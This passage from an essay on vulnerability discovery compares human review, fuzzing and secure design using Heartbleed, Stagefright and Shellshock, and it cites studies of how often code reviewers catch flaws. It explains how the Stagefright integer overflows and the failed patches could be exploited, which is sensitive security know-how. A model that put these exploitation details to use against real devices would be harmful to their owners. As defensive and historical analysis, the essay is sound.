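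These dates suggest that the audit was quick. If both bugs prompted Mehta, who was on Google's security team, he started in March and had found Heartbleed by about the 21st, within three weeks. The flaw had been in public code for two years. This is the best evidence here for human review, since Mehta needed no new method. He had the right background and had decided that this code was worth the tedium of an audit.

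We cannot work out a success rate from a single success, though, because we do not know how many people had read the same lines looking for ways to attack the software and found nothing. As Carvalho and colleagues remark about security tools, people rarely report unsuccessful attempts. Someone may also have found the flaw earlier and kept it secret. Bloomberg reported that American spies had known about it and used it, but the US government denied this and Mehta thought it unlikely. Wheeler cites a search of four large collections of recorded network traffic that found no attacks from before the disclosure, but this does not rule out a few carefully targeted ones.

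Mehta could not say why Heartbleed had lasted so long. He thought that scrutiny of TLS software had recently reached a "critical mass", as each bug encouraged people to look for others. When asked about the future, he said similar bugs might remain undiscovered in two other libraries that many programs depend on, zlib (for compression) and libjpeg (for images).

### Codenomicon's independent find

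Engineers at Codenomicon came across Heartbleed while updating the company's fuzzing tool for network software, and were not looking for a flaw in OpenSSL. Antti Karjalainen gave his account in Business Insider's *How A Group Of Engineers Uncovered The Biggest Bug The Internet Has*. He and his colleague Riku Hietamäki were working on Safeguard, a new feature meant to recognise kinds of vulnerability that the tool could not detect before, and Karjalainen had just added support for heartbeats.

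One of the test messages got a reply that was "unusually large". The two men then wrote a different test to check whether the server was leaking data, and the server sent back as much of its memory as they asked for. The next day another colleague, Marko Laakso, found that the copy of OpenSSL in Codenomicon's own product was leaking private keys.

In International Business Times' *Heartbleed Bug*, Codenomicon's chief executive, David Chartier, said that the flaw went unnoticed because testing encryption software by hand takes so much work, and that automation was the key to finding it. That conclusion favours his company's product. He described the method as sending unexpected messages until one makes the software crash. But his engineers noticed a reply of the wrong size and did not report a crash. A person had to see what the reply might mean and design the second test.

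The find also fits the attention view better than Chartier's account suggests. Codenomicon's engineers specialised in this kind of testing, but they found the flaw about two years after the release, when they added support for heartbeats. The fuzzer and the human readers had both been looking at other things. (Whether fuzzing could have found Heartbleed much earlier is a separate question, which later experiments address.)

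Two groups found the same two-year-old flaw within a fortnight, which may seem suspicious. Mehta's idea of a critical mass would partly explain the timing if the bugs of February and March had also made TLS software a more attractive target for people who build testing tools. Karjalainen does not say whether they did, and the timing may also have been a coincidence.

### Should it have taken Mehta?

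Dan Kaminsky knew and admired Mehta, but Mehta's discovery of the flaw did not reassure him. In *Be Still My Breaking Heart*, he complained that finding it should not have taken "absolute heroism", one of the smartest people in the field and years of waiting, when the patch plainly contained a length field. He thought that the standard's other authors, the people who prepared OpenSSL's releases and the operating system distributors should all have caught it. He considered heartbeats a useful feature. When he remarked that OpenSSL would have been safer if nobody had added anything, he was complaining that the project could not safely add even something this simple.

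His objection is difficult for defenders of human review to answer. If the flaw was easy to see, it is hard to excuse Henson for missing it, since Marquess calls him a world-class talent and he had the relevant lines in front of him at least once, probably twice. If the flaw was hard to see, a larger crowd of ordinary readers might not have helped either, and OpenSSL needed more people like Mehta, who are rare.

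How hard the missing check is to notice probably depends on what the reader is trying to do. It is easy to find for someone who has time and is asking where the code verifies each number it receives from outside. A busy reviewer who wants to know whether a new feature works can easily overlook it, especially when the code comes from an author of the standard. Kaminsky was also writing after the disclosure, when everyone knew which field to look at, and hindsight makes a flaw like this seem much more obvious than it was. But the critics are still partly right, because a review can take place and be recorded without anyone having asked the question that would expose the flaw.

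Kaminsky himself ended up close to the attention view on the remedy. He said any change to the file that handles incoming internet traffic in Linux would set off a hundred alerts among people watching for mistakes, not all of them friendly. By contrast, too few defenders were watching OpenSSL this way. He wanted the industry to work out which code the world economy depends on and pay for its upkeep, so that finds like Mehta's would no longer happen by accident.

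### What changed after 2014

Some of that money arrived quickly. The Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative in 2014 to support essential free software. According to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*, the initiative paid Henson and Andy Polyakov, another of OpenSSL's main developers, to work on the library. It also enabled the team's first meeting in 15 years. Until then, most of the developers had never met more than one of the others.

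In iTnews' *Stemming Heartbleed with the human element* (2016), team member Tim Hudson described the other changes. Before Heartbleed the project had no written policies, and its main developers were overworked. By 2016 it had more people and more structure, and Hudson called sorting out the staffing "the single most important outcome". He also said that a project needs several experienced reviewers for each change, and that "you have to be sure they are actually reviewing it".

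The Initiative assessed OpenSSL against its own list of good practices and found that the project had failed more than a third of them before Heartbleed and met all of them by 2016. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the Initiative was grading a project it had funded, and the list covers how developers work, not how many flaws remain in the code. It is hard to tell from the list whether the new reviewers would catch another missing line.

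The developers also removed the heartbeat feature, first for TLS, leaving it as an option for DTLS, and then altogether after Hanno Böck argued that nobody seemed to have a real use for it. A contributor to the openssl-users mailing list who doubted this looked into the decision and found that one developer had written the change and Hudson had approved it, with little discussion.

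## The view that search and reading work as a pair: Stagefright in Android

Discoveries in the Bash and OpenSSL cases can usually be credited to one method. Joshua Drake's discoveries in Stagefright are harder to credit to either fuzzing or reading alone, because he did both on the same code in the same weeks and used each to guide the other. People who think the two methods work best together therefore rely heavily on his results. The case also includes two failed fixes, which are at least as instructive as the discoveries.

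### How a video message reached the library

Besides playing media files, Stagefright reads their metadata, such as a video's dimensions, so that apps can show a thumbnail. In 2015 it ran inside a background process called mediaserver, which started with the phone and restarted automatically after a crash. Drake surveyed 51 devices and found that mediaserver could record sound, use the camera and connect to the internet on all of them. An attacker who took over this process alone could spy on the phone's owner.

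Drake counted at least eleven ways to get a file to the library, including web pages, downloads, email and memory cards. He was most worried about MMS, which phones use to send pictures and videos as messages. Google's Hangouts and Messenger apps fetched an incoming video automatically and handed it to Stagefright while still preparing the notification. The attack could therefore succeed before the owner knew that a message had arrived, and the attacker's code could then suppress the notification. The attacker needed only a phone number. Google (2015) announced in its August security bulletin that it had changed both apps to stop passing media on automatically.

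### How an enormous number produces a tiny buffer

An MP4 video file is a series of chunks. Each chunk starts with a four-byte size and a four-letter label. A size too large for four bytes can be stored in eight instead. One large function in Stagefright reads the label and processes the chunk accordingly.

Chunks labelled "tx3g" hold formatting data for text such as subtitles. A file can contain several for the same track, and Stagefright joined them. For each new chunk, it added the chunk's declared size to the size of the data already stored and set aside a buffer of that total. Then it copied the old data into the buffer and read the new data after it. Stagefright didn't check whether the declared size was plausible.

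Mark Brand, of Google's Project Zero security team, built a small file to show what could go wrong. Its first tx3g chunk was 24 bytes long. The second gave its own size as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, the largest number that fits in eight bytes. The true total is this:

24 + 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 = 18,446,744,073,709,551,639

That is 24 more than the largest number eight bytes can store. The first step past the maximum resets the count to 0, and the remaining 23 steps bring it to 23. Stagefright therefore set aside 23 bytes and copied 24 into them.

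An overflow this small would probably not crash the phone's media process, but an attacker could choose both numbers. In Brand's full attack, the first chunk was 64 bytes and the second had a declared size 32 below the wrap-round point. Stagefright set aside 32 bytes and copied 64. The extra 32 bytes overwrote an object that the parser was about to use, which let Brand take control. He had to guess where some code lay in memory, but mediaserver restarted after each wrong guess, so he could keep trying. A former colleague recalls in Isosceles' *The Legacy of Stagefright* that the attack took between 30 seconds and an hour to succeed.

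### Drake's first round: dull crashes and useful reading

Drake concentrated on MP4 because it seemed complicated, had the most code of any format in the library, and shared that code with two other formats. In the first round he ran a simple fuzzer on real phones for about a week. It produced about 6,200 crashes from about 20 distinct bugs, none of which he thought very interesting.

Drake read the code while the fuzzer ran, turning to the code around each crash as the fuzzer found it. This turned up about five memory corruption flaws that the fuzzer had not reported, which became CVE-2015-1538 (covering four flaws) and CVE-2015-1539. Isosceles describes the work much as supporters of the pair view do, saying that Drake used the crashes to find fragile code and then audited it line by line.

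Brand's post happens to contain a good illustration. When he first put a tx3g chunk into a file with no video track, mediaserver crashed on a different bug, because the code tried to use a track that did not exist. Someone sorting thousands of crashes could easily dismiss this one as harmless. But it happens only a few lines above the addition that overflows, so anyone who opened the code to understand the dull crash would have had the serious flaw on the same screen. (Drake found the tx3g flaw later, with AFL, so this is not how it came to light.)

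It is less clear how much the crashes helped Drake. He could find the parser's main function without them by opening a video under a debugger and seeing which code ran. That function handles between 80 and 140 kinds of chunk, depending on the version of Android, so "near a crash" could cover a lot of code. He might have found some of the five flaws just as quickly by reading alone, but nobody has tested this.

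Mozilla shipped its own copy of Stagefright in the Firefox browser. In March 2015, Drake's report *Security Vulnerability in StageFright MP4 Processing* described a flaw he had found by auditing the source. Jean-Yves Avenard, a Mozilla developer, wrote a patch that removed this flaw and five others that an attacker could have exploited in a similar way. When Drake later went through his remaining fixes, he found that Avenard's changes seemed to have dealt with all the critical issues. Drake's list by then probably included flaws he had found by fuzzing with AFL, and Avenard apparently fixed them without running a fuzzer himself. But Avenard had a detailed report of one flaw, which showed him where to start and what kind of mistake to look for. A crash can help someone reading the code in the same way, though usually not as much.

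### Intel's earlier campaign and the check that overflowed

Blanda and his team at Intel fuzzed Stagefright before Drake did and first reported flaws to Google in March 2014. With fewer than 20 devices, they got tens of thousands of crashes a week, too many to sort by hand, so they wrote a program to group crashes by where in the code they occurred. In his slides, Drake credits them with seven reports that Google accepted as security issues, three of which it fixed. Those three received CVE numbers in November 2014.

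Intel found many more crashes than Drake, but its campaign left in place at least seven of the ten flaws that Drake found. If search and reading work as a pair, the difference was how closely somebody read the code afterwards. That explanation is plausible, though Blanda describes tools for tracing a crash to its line of source code, so Intel's team did some reading too. Drake also had the advantage of going second, and he gives Intel's published results as one of his reasons for choosing the library.

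The remaining three flaws weaken the case for reading. INCIBE's *CVE-2014-7915* (2015), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, has the same internal Google bug number as one of the three bugs in the failed repair of July 2014. The entries *CVE-2014-7916* (2015) and *CVE-2014-7917* (2015) match the other two. So only two of the five flaws that Drake found by reading were new. Intel's fuzzing had exposed the other three a year earlier. Google thought it had fixed them, but the mistake in the repair left users exposed.

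One of the three concerned a table of timings inside the video. The file states how many entries the table has, and each entry takes up two four-byte numbers. In simplified form, the repair added this check:

```
allocSize = entries × 2 × 4
if allocSize is more than SIZE_MAX, reject the file
```

`SIZE_MAX` is the largest size the program can handle, which was 4,294,967,295 on most phones of the time. The programmer put the result in an eight-byte variable, `allocSize`, so that it would have room for a larger number. But the computer does the multiplication first, and because all three factors are four-byte numbers, it keeps only four bytes of the answer. Here is what happens if a file declares 536,870,913 entries:

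| Step | What the programmer intended | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| Entries × 2 | 1,073,741,826 | 1,073,741,826 |
| Result × 4 bytes | 4,294,967,304 | 8 |
| Is that more than 4,294,967,295? | Yes, so reject the file | No, so carry on |

The next line calculated the buffer's size, and the result wrapped round in the same way. Unless the compiler had added its own check, Stagefright set aside 8 bytes for a table that needed over 4 billion. The new check could never reject a file, because a four-byte result is never larger than the largest four-byte number. Converting one factor to an eight-byte number before multiplying would have fixed the check. Testing the repaired version with Intel's original crashing files should have exposed the mistake, since the check changed nothing.

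### The second round: AFL on the same code

For his second round, Drake wrote a harness and ran AFL on powerful hardware for about three weeks at roughly 3,200 tests a second, or nearly six billion tests if it never paused. He ran it with and without AddressSanitizer, which can expose small overflows like the one in Brand's test file.

AFL found five more flaws that Drake rated critical, along with many less serious ones. In its August bulletin, Google also rated four of the five critical. It rated the fifth, an over-read, low severity because an attacker could only use it to crash mediaserver.

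This round favours automated search much more than the first, although Drake still regularly had to stop AFL, work out what the crashes meant, fix the bugs and start it again. The fixes probably helped the search as well as the users, because a program that crashes early in a file never reaches the rest of it. By the end, he reported, Stagefright's MP4 code "fuzzed clean". Writers who apply the phrase to the whole library overstate his result.

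Blanda's team also ran a version of AFL adapted for Android directly on Android devices. Its seeds covered every combination of video format and file type in Android's compatibility rules, whereas Drake had begun his first round with the smallest file possible. This search found one critical flaw, CVE-2015-3832. According to *CVE-2015-3832 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the flaw was in the file that contains the MP4 parser and involved the declared sizes of NAL units, the packets that hold compressed video.

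That flaw is not among Drake's ten. He may have left it out because Google already knew about it, but his harness may also have missed it. Intel's devices decoded the videos, while Drake told Mozilla that the most serious flaws he had found by then all involved reading metadata, which happens before decoding. If his harness stopped at the metadata, AFL could have run for years without testing how Stagefright handled those packets.

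### Drake's own patch, and who noticed the mistake

Drake sent Google patches along with his reports. SecurityWeek reports that his fix for the tx3g overflow changed only four lines and that, by his account, Google accepted his patches within 48 hours. The fix added this check before the dangerous addition:

```
if (SIZE_MAX - chunk_size <= size) {
    return ERROR_MALFORMED;
}
```

Here `chunk_size` is the declared size of the new chunk and `size` is the amount of data already stored. Drake used subtraction in the check to avoid the addition that overflowed. The check works for any declared size that fits in four bytes. If 24 bytes are already stored and the new chunk has a declared size of 4,294,967,290, the subtraction leaves 5, which is less than 24, so Stagefright rejects the file.

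But a chunk's size can take up eight bytes. With the size from Brand's test file, the subtraction is 4,294,967,295 − 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. The true answer is negative, so the result wraps round to 4,294,967,296. This is more than 24, so the file passes the check. The addition then gives 23, as before.

Brand admits that the check looks sufficient at a glance. Google had the patch from about early May 2015, and its partners had been told of the flaws by 25 June, but nobody seems to have spotted the problem until Google began distributing the fix. Several people then did, including Jordan Gruskovnjak of the security company Exodus Intelligence and Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero. Google learned of the problem on 7 August, according to AppleInsider's *Google's initial Android Stagefright patch inadequate, forced to issue second fix*. The same day, Kralevich (2015) changed one line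 in *MPEG4Extractor.cpp* so that Stagefright would first reject any chunk larger than `SIZE_MAX`. Zimperium, Drake's employer, acknowledged in *The Latest on Stagefright* that the mistake was in a patch he had supplied. The new flaw became CVE-2015-3864, and Google (2015) released the correction for its Nexus devices with its September bulletin.

Avenard's version for Firefox would have avoided this. Mozilla rejected any chunk whose size needed more than four bytes, so no such chunk reached the later calculations.

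AFL seems to have missed the mistake too. Drake fixed bugs as he went, so the final, clean runs probably included his faulty patch. He may have built his harness as a 64-bit program, which would be natural on a large modern computer, though he does not say. Mediaserver was a 32-bit program, in which `SIZE_MAX` is a four-byte number. In a 64-bit program it is an eight-byte number and Drake's check works, so AFL would have been testing a version without the flaw. It is also possible that AFL never produced the right pair of chunks.

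### What turned up after the code "fuzzed clean"

In October's bulletin, Google (2015) listed 15 more critical CVE numbers for Stagefright. One of them covered 14 bugs that Google had found itself, so the bulletin covered 28 bugs in all. Of the other 14, one was reported in May and 13 between 31 July and 21 August, in the weeks after Drake's work made the news. The finders included Drake and researchers at Qihoo 360, Trend Micro, Alibaba and Baidu.

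These bugs show that a clean result for one format did little to protect a phone, because an attacker could send a file in any format the library accepted. They do not disprove Drake's claim, since the library handled many formats and the bulletin does not specify how many of the bugs were in the MP4 code. The clearest counterexample is the faulty tx3g patch, because the fault was certainly in that code and his own work had introduced it.

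The October flaw that got the most publicity was in libutils, a general-purpose library that had been on every Android device since 2008, rather than in Stagefright itself. In eWeek's *Stagefright 2 Exposes Another Billion Android Phones to Risk* (2015), Drake said his new attack also needed a second flaw, Stagefright's careless use of libutils, which let an attacker reach the first. He wanted Google to fix both, in case other code used libutils in the same way. He had sent in eight more reports by then, and Google had rejected some of them as duplicates. A year later Drake wrote that people had disclosed "a multitude of additional vulnerabilities" in Stagefright.

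The burst of reports in August fits the attention view at least as well as the pair view, because the finders clearly started looking at Stagefright once it was famous. Google named them but not their methods, so we cannot tell how many fuzzed, read the code, or did both.

### Whether Stagefright tests expert review

No public record shows that experts had reviewed the Stagefright library heavily before 2015, though critics of human review often use it as an example. Drake told Mozilla that the library's code "was written without any regard for security or stability". Isosceles calls the MP4 code undertested and describes Android's security team at the time as small and stuck reacting to daily reports. When Drake looked for earlier research, he found two fuzzing projects and a 2008 study of the media engine that Stagefright replaced. As with Bash, the flaws' survival mostly shows that few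 people had looked for them.

Mozilla is a partial exception. Avenard said that its developers had been fixing vulnerabilities in their copy for over two years, and he called the number of bugs for so little code "a remarkable achievement". The developers were capable and had good reason to care, but they still left critical flaws in place. They may, however, have been fixing bugs as they came up rather than auditing the code. Avenard's success once he had Drake's report suggests that the flaws were not especially hard to see.

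The two failed repairs are a much better test of review than the original flaws. Both involved a few lines of code and a known mistake, and whoever approved them had every reason to check the arithmetic. The second came from one of the leading experts on the library. Both were still wrong because they mixed up four-byte and eight-byte numbers. Gruskovnjak and Silvanovich were looking at the same few lines when they caught the second mistake, but they probably had a different question in mind. Someone accepting a patch tends to ask whether it stops the reported attack, whereas Gruskovnjak looked for a file that could still get past it, and made one.

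## The view that design matters more than detection

Both failed repairs to Stagefright were hand-written checks that made the same kind of arithmetic mistake as the code they protected. People who put design first expect such failures. They think reviewers and fuzzers will always miss some flaws, so engineers should build systems in which flaws do little harm or cannot occur. Their best example is Florian Weimer's patch to Bash, which kept outsiders' text away from the parser.

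### How Weimer's patch worked

Before Weimer's patch, Bash treated any environment variable whose value began with `() {` as an exported function, and an outsider could send such a value. The patch changed the names of the variables that carried functions.

| Where the variable comes from | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of Bash, passing on a function called `greet` | `greet=() { echo hello; }` | `BASH_FUNC_greet()=() { echo hello; }` |
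| A web server, passing on a visitor's cookie | `HTTP_COOKIE=() { echo hello; }` | `HTTP_COOKIE=() { echo hello; }` |

When a patched copy of Bash starts, it checks each variable's name as well as its value. Unless the name has both the prefix `BASH_FUNC_` and the suffix `()`, Bash keeps the value as plain text without parsing it. Outsiders can usually choose a variable's value but not its name. Even the SSH logins that worried Chazelas accept only names that begin with "LC_". Anyone who can set any name usually controls the program already.

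The idea came from several people. Zalewski suggested a prefix on the day the original flaw became public, and another developer, Eric Blake, suggested marking functions with characters that cannot appear in an ordinary variable's name. Zalewski had also wondered about a switch that would enable function imports only on request. Weimer sent his patch to Ramey and a public mailing list the next day, and explained why he doubted the switch would work. People often define functions in a login file and expect them to reach a shell that starts several programs later, where the switch would probably be missing.

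### Why Zalewski preferred it to the separate fixes

Ramey's first two patches each corrected a mistake that somebody had just reported. According to LWN, Zalewski thought the first patch was fragile because it relied on two assumptions about the parser, both of which soon proved wrong. One was that parsing an untrusted function would not affect the commands Bash ran afterwards, which Ormandy's bug disproved within hours. The other was that the parser had none of the memory bugs common in C programs, although its developers had probably never expected hostile input. Wheeler complained in a reply to Ramey that fixing such bugs one at a time was "whack-a-mole".

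Weimer's patch did not depend on either assumption. Zalewski wrote that it "does not eliminate the problems, but shields the underlying parser from untrusted inputs". He told users who had installed it that they were safe from both bugs he had found with AFL and did not need to worry about the status of each one. Red Hat had sent a version to its customers early on 26 September, five days before Zalewski published the details and probably before he had found either bug.

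On 27 September Ormandy asked Ramey whether he would accept the new approach, since the remaining parser bugs would then no longer be security issues. Ramey agreed and released it that night, with the suffix changed to `%%`. According to the patch note from Bash (2014), one aim was to stop "depending only on an environment variable's contents" to recognise a function. Böck still wanted the parser bugs fixed for good, and Ramey released the last of those repairs on 5 October.

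This is strong evidence for design, because the patch protected people from flaws its author did not need to know about. But the patch also depended on detection, since Weimer wrote it only after Chazelas had found the original flaw and others had shown that the first repair was inadequate. Wheeler replies that programmers could have followed the underlying rule without knowing of any flaw. The rule is that a program sharing a space, such as the environment, with other programs should reserve names for its own use.

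Debian and Ubuntu are a better example of protection in advance. Years before Shellshock, both had switched their default shell for running scripts from Bash to a smaller one called dash, which was not vulnerable. By Wheeler's count, dash has 14,208 lines of code, about an eighth as many as Bash. Debian and Ubuntu systems were much less exposed than Red Hat's, though some of their programs still called Bash. The security benefit was partly luck, because both had switched mainly for speed.

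### Wheeler's case for simpler code

In his essay on Heartbleed, Wheeler says developers should first simplify the code until it is obviously correct, and then limit what each part of the program may do, so that any remaining flaw does less damage. He also lists many ways to find flaws, but treats them as a backstop because even the best developers make mistakes.

Wheeler argues that OpenSSL was too complex for either tools or people to check reliably. Several commercial static analysis tools, which look for faults in source code without running it, missed Heartbleed. He blames the code's many layers of indirection, which the tools couldn't follow because they take shortcuts to finish in a reasonable time. GrammaTech's tool could track data arriving from the network, but the company normally left this feature off because it was too slow. The tool found the flaw once someone turned the feature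 on for the right section of code. The only exception to these failures that Wheeler knows of is CQual++, a free tool, and his evidence is a report from an anonymous user at a government laboratory.

His example of human review is from 2006, when someone at Debian changed OpenSSL to silence a warning from a testing tool. The change broke the random number generator that encryption keys depend on. The person had asked for help, but the code was so complex that others did not see the danger.

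Wheeler admits that he has seen no rigorous data showing that simpler code is safer. Heartbleed also only partly fits his argument. Complexity explains why the tools missed the bug better than it explains why Henson did, because he was reviewing the lines where the check should have been. Simplifying code can also mean giving up features that people need. LibreSSL, a project that copied OpenSSL to clean it up, dropped support for long-obsolete computers, but also for the validation that the US government requires.

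Limiting privileges seems a better answer to Heartbleed, which exposed the memory of the process that handled the connection. If a separate process had held the private key and used it on request without handing it over, the attack could not have reached the key, though visitors' passwords could still have leaked. Wheeler counts this separation as a way to reduce damage rather than a full remedy, since some code must handle the key and that code may have its own flaws.

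### What Android changed after 2015

Google used both separation and automatic checks when it rebuilt Android's media software. *Hardening the media stack* (Austin and Vander Stoep, 2016) presents the changes as a response to the Stagefright bugs, in addition to the monthly patches. SecurityWeek reports that Google had been patching critical flaws in mediaserver almost every month since those bugs made headlines.

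In Android N, released in 2016, Google split mediaserver into several processes, each confined to a sandbox with as few permissions as possible. Android Authority quotes Google as saying that Stagefright now had "access to very few permissions". After the change, an attacker who took over Stagefright would probably need a second flaw to reach the camera or microphone, which the old mediaserver could use directly.

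Google also had the compiler add checks to the arithmetic in all the media code. If a result overflows, the process stops immediately. With Brand's test file, Stagefright would have stopped at the addition instead of allocating a buffer that was too small.

The test should also have caught both failed repairs, because each faulty check contained a calculation that wrapped round. Drake's subtraction would have triggered it and stopped the process before the addition, as would the multiplication in the July 2014 repair. With the test in place, a programmer does not have to foresee the particular file an attacker will send. Nine of Drake's ten bugs were overflows or underflows, which is consistent with Google's (2016) statement that the tests prevent most of the reported Stagefright flaws.

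The tests do not stop every attack. An attacker can still crash the process, and the tests do not catch an over-read that involves no faulty arithmetic. They were also hard to introduce, because much ordinary code overflows harmlessly and the tests would have turned each of those overflows into a crash. Google's media team had to find and fix them first, a "large effort" spent mostly on mistakes no attacker could use. The team left some overflows in place, mainly for speed, after checking that they were safe, so the new design still involved human review.

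### Moving new code to memory-safe languages

A memory-safe language automatically does most of the checks that C and C++ leave to the programmer. In the earlier example of the 20 boxes, a memory-safe program would stop at the ninth. Android's developers have long used Java, but they can also use Rust for low-level code because it gives them similar control over the machine to C++.

Google has published the results for Android. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20 percent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. Because the count also fell steeply, the smaller share probably doesn't just reflect an increase in other flaws.

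Vander Stoep also compares the rate of these flaws by language. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust with one known memory-safety vulnerability, which Google fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. He calls this a reduction of more than 1,000 times, and dividing the two rates gives about 5,000.

The exact ratio means little, because it depends on a single flaw. Researchers have also had far longer to find flaws in the older code, and Google is judging a policy it chose itself. Even if 99 more flaws lay hidden in the Rust code, though, its rate would be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

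Rust may also make review easier. Vander Stoep found that Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. He compared similar-sized changes made by overlapping groups of Google developers. But Google did not assign the work at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work people chose to do in Rust.

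The one flaw in the Rust code, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image library. It was in "unsafe" code, the about 4 percent of Android's Rust code where programmers can do things the compiler cannot check. The flaw was still harmless on phones with Android's standard memory allocator, the software that hands out buffers. This allocator puts forbidden areas of memory around some buffers, and a program that runs into one crashes instead of overwriting other data. Although an unclear crash report slowed the engineers down, the crash helped Google find the flaw, so a measure meant to limit damage also improved detection.

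### What to do about old code

Wheeler thinks that choosing a safer language takes little or no effort at the start of a project, but that moving an existing program like OpenSSL to one would take a lot. A rewrite can also introduce new mistakes into code that worked.

Google leaves most old code alone and writes new code in safer languages. The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* summarises Google's reasoning that old code has fewer flaws over time as people find and fix them, so the company gains most by no longer adding new ones. Android's memory vulnerabilities fell without a full rewrite, which supports this reasoning.

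The argument is weaker for code that nobody examines. Flaws in old code become rarer only if somebody finds them, and the original Shellshock flaw lasted 25 years. Android has a large security team and many outside researchers looking for bugs, whereas almost nobody was looking at Bash's function imports. For neglected code, it is probably better to cut off outsiders' access, as Weimer did. That takes far less work than a rewrite.

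### Flaws that a safer language would not prevent

The original Shellshock flaw was not a memory error, so a version of Bash written in Rust with the same import feature could also have had it. Wheeler notes that a programmer can write an interpreter in any language. Most Android vulnerabilities are now not memory errors either, so using Rust leaves a large part of the problem unsolved.

Wheeler's remedy is to separate data from code. Wheeler advises developers to ask whether an attacker could send data that the program would treat as code, and to close that route if so. For example, a website can tell a browser to run scripts only from sources on an approved list, so that a script hidden in a visitor's comment does not run. But Wheeler accepts that complete separation is often impractical, because fonts and PDF files contain code and a shell exists to run commands.

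### Designs need review too

Bash's function export was a design decision, and apparently nobody checked whether it was safe to import functions from any variable. Two sensible designs can also undermine each other. Android's unpredictable memory addresses were meant to make attacks harder, but mediaserver restarted automatically, so Brand could keep guessing the addresses. Drake says in the abstract of a 2016 talk that he too had written working attacks despite Android's protections.

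Weimer's patch also caused problems. Weimer reported in *Healing the bash fork* (2014) that the new variable names caused error messages in `at`, a program that schedules commands, and that Linux distributions were using different versions of his scheme. Ramey's version also rejected some function names that Google's style guide recommended, which broke programs that followed the guide. In a message defending Ramey, Zalewski said he would gladly have removed the feature, but agreed that the worries about existing programs were valid. NetBSD and FreeBSD went further than Weimer and turned off automatic imports by default.

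A good design can still leave much less to review. To check Weimer's patch, a reader has to examine a short piece of code and consider whether outsiders can set a variable with the special name. Without the patch, the reader has to be sure that the whole parser is free of dangerous bugs. The design also makes testing simpler. Early test scripts looked only for the original flaw and passed copies of Bash that were still vulnerable. Zalewski's later one-line test checks whether Bash imports a function from an ordinary variable at all, so it covers parser bugs that nobody has found yet.

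But somebody has to realise there is a boundary to protect. Bash's manual said that functions could be exported, but did not explain how. Wheeler thinks that if the developers had documented every way Bash processed its environment at startup, somebody would probably have noticed the danger much sooner. A person would still have had to spot it, but by reading about a page of documentation instead of 116,000 lines of code.

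## How many flaws do trained reviewers catch?

Even documentation helps only if a reader notices the danger in it. People who blame the three cases on a lack of attention think more readers, or better ones, would have caught the flaws, while those who favour fuzzing or better design expect capable people to keep missing flaws however many of them look. The cases cannot settle this, because nobody knows how many people read the faulty code and found nothing. In an experiment, researchers can count everyone who misses a flaw because they plant it themselves.

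### Reviewers who were not thinking about security

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 volunteers to review a change to a Java program for managing staff holidays. Most worked in software, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The change was about 140 lines long and contained everything a reviewer needed to spot the flaw. The researchers did not mention security beforehand.

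Each volunteer reviewed one of two versions, assigned at random. One version pasted text from outside into a database query, which let an attacker rewrite the query. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a standard textbook example, and 52 of 80 people found it (65 percent). The other version accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. Only 14 of 66 people found that flaw (21 percent). (The paper's text gives 18 percent, which does not match its own counts.) The second result is the better guide to Heartbleed, where OpenSSL also accepted a number from outside without checking it.

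The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, unrelated to security, to check that people were making an effort. Of the 66 people who reviewed code with the unchecked number, 37 found the ordinary bug, so carelessness does not explain the difference.

The researchers then told everyone who had missed the vulnerability that the code contained one, without naming the type, and invited them to look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. Several people in the second group had taken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Of the 146 volunteers, 60 never found the flaw.

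People did better if they reviewed code often, or if they usually thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own. Years of professional experience made no clear difference.

### Instructions and checklists

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether instructions help by giving them at the start, rather than after a failed review, when reviewers have already formed a view of the code. They asked 150 people, again mostly working developers, to review 160 lines of Java that registered users for a website. The code had two flaws. It wrote users' private details to a log file if a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

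| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| An instruction to look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The instruction and a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The instruction and a 7-item checklist written for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper's abstract describes this as an eightfold increase in the probability of finding a flaw, but it was the odds that rose eightfold. Counting both flaws together, reviewers found 12 percent without the instruction and 54 percent with it, about four and a half times as many. That is still a very large effect for a sentence or two of instructions.

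The checklists produced no measurable improvement, even though the long one had an item for each flaw. Some reviewers didn't know enough to answer the items correctly. One reviewer with a checklist saw that the program used MD5 and "estimated during the review that it was a good choice".

Reviewers apparently seldom look for security flaws unprompted. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked about 180 developers what they focus on during code review, and only 9 mentioned security. Once the researchers brought it up, 111 said they always considered it. That is hard to believe given how few had mentioned it, and the experiments suggest that the first answer is closer to what reviewers do.

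Reviewers' years of experience again made no measurable difference in the 2022 experiment. Reviewers who spent longer on the code found the logging flaw more often, but there was no clear effect for the MD5 flaw. While preparing the experiment, Braz and colleagues gave the code to two security engineers, who both found both flaws. Specialists may therefore do much better than ordinary developers, but two people are too few to estimate how often specialists catch such flaws.

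In an older experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to do a security review of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report possible flaws.

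### What a clean review is worth

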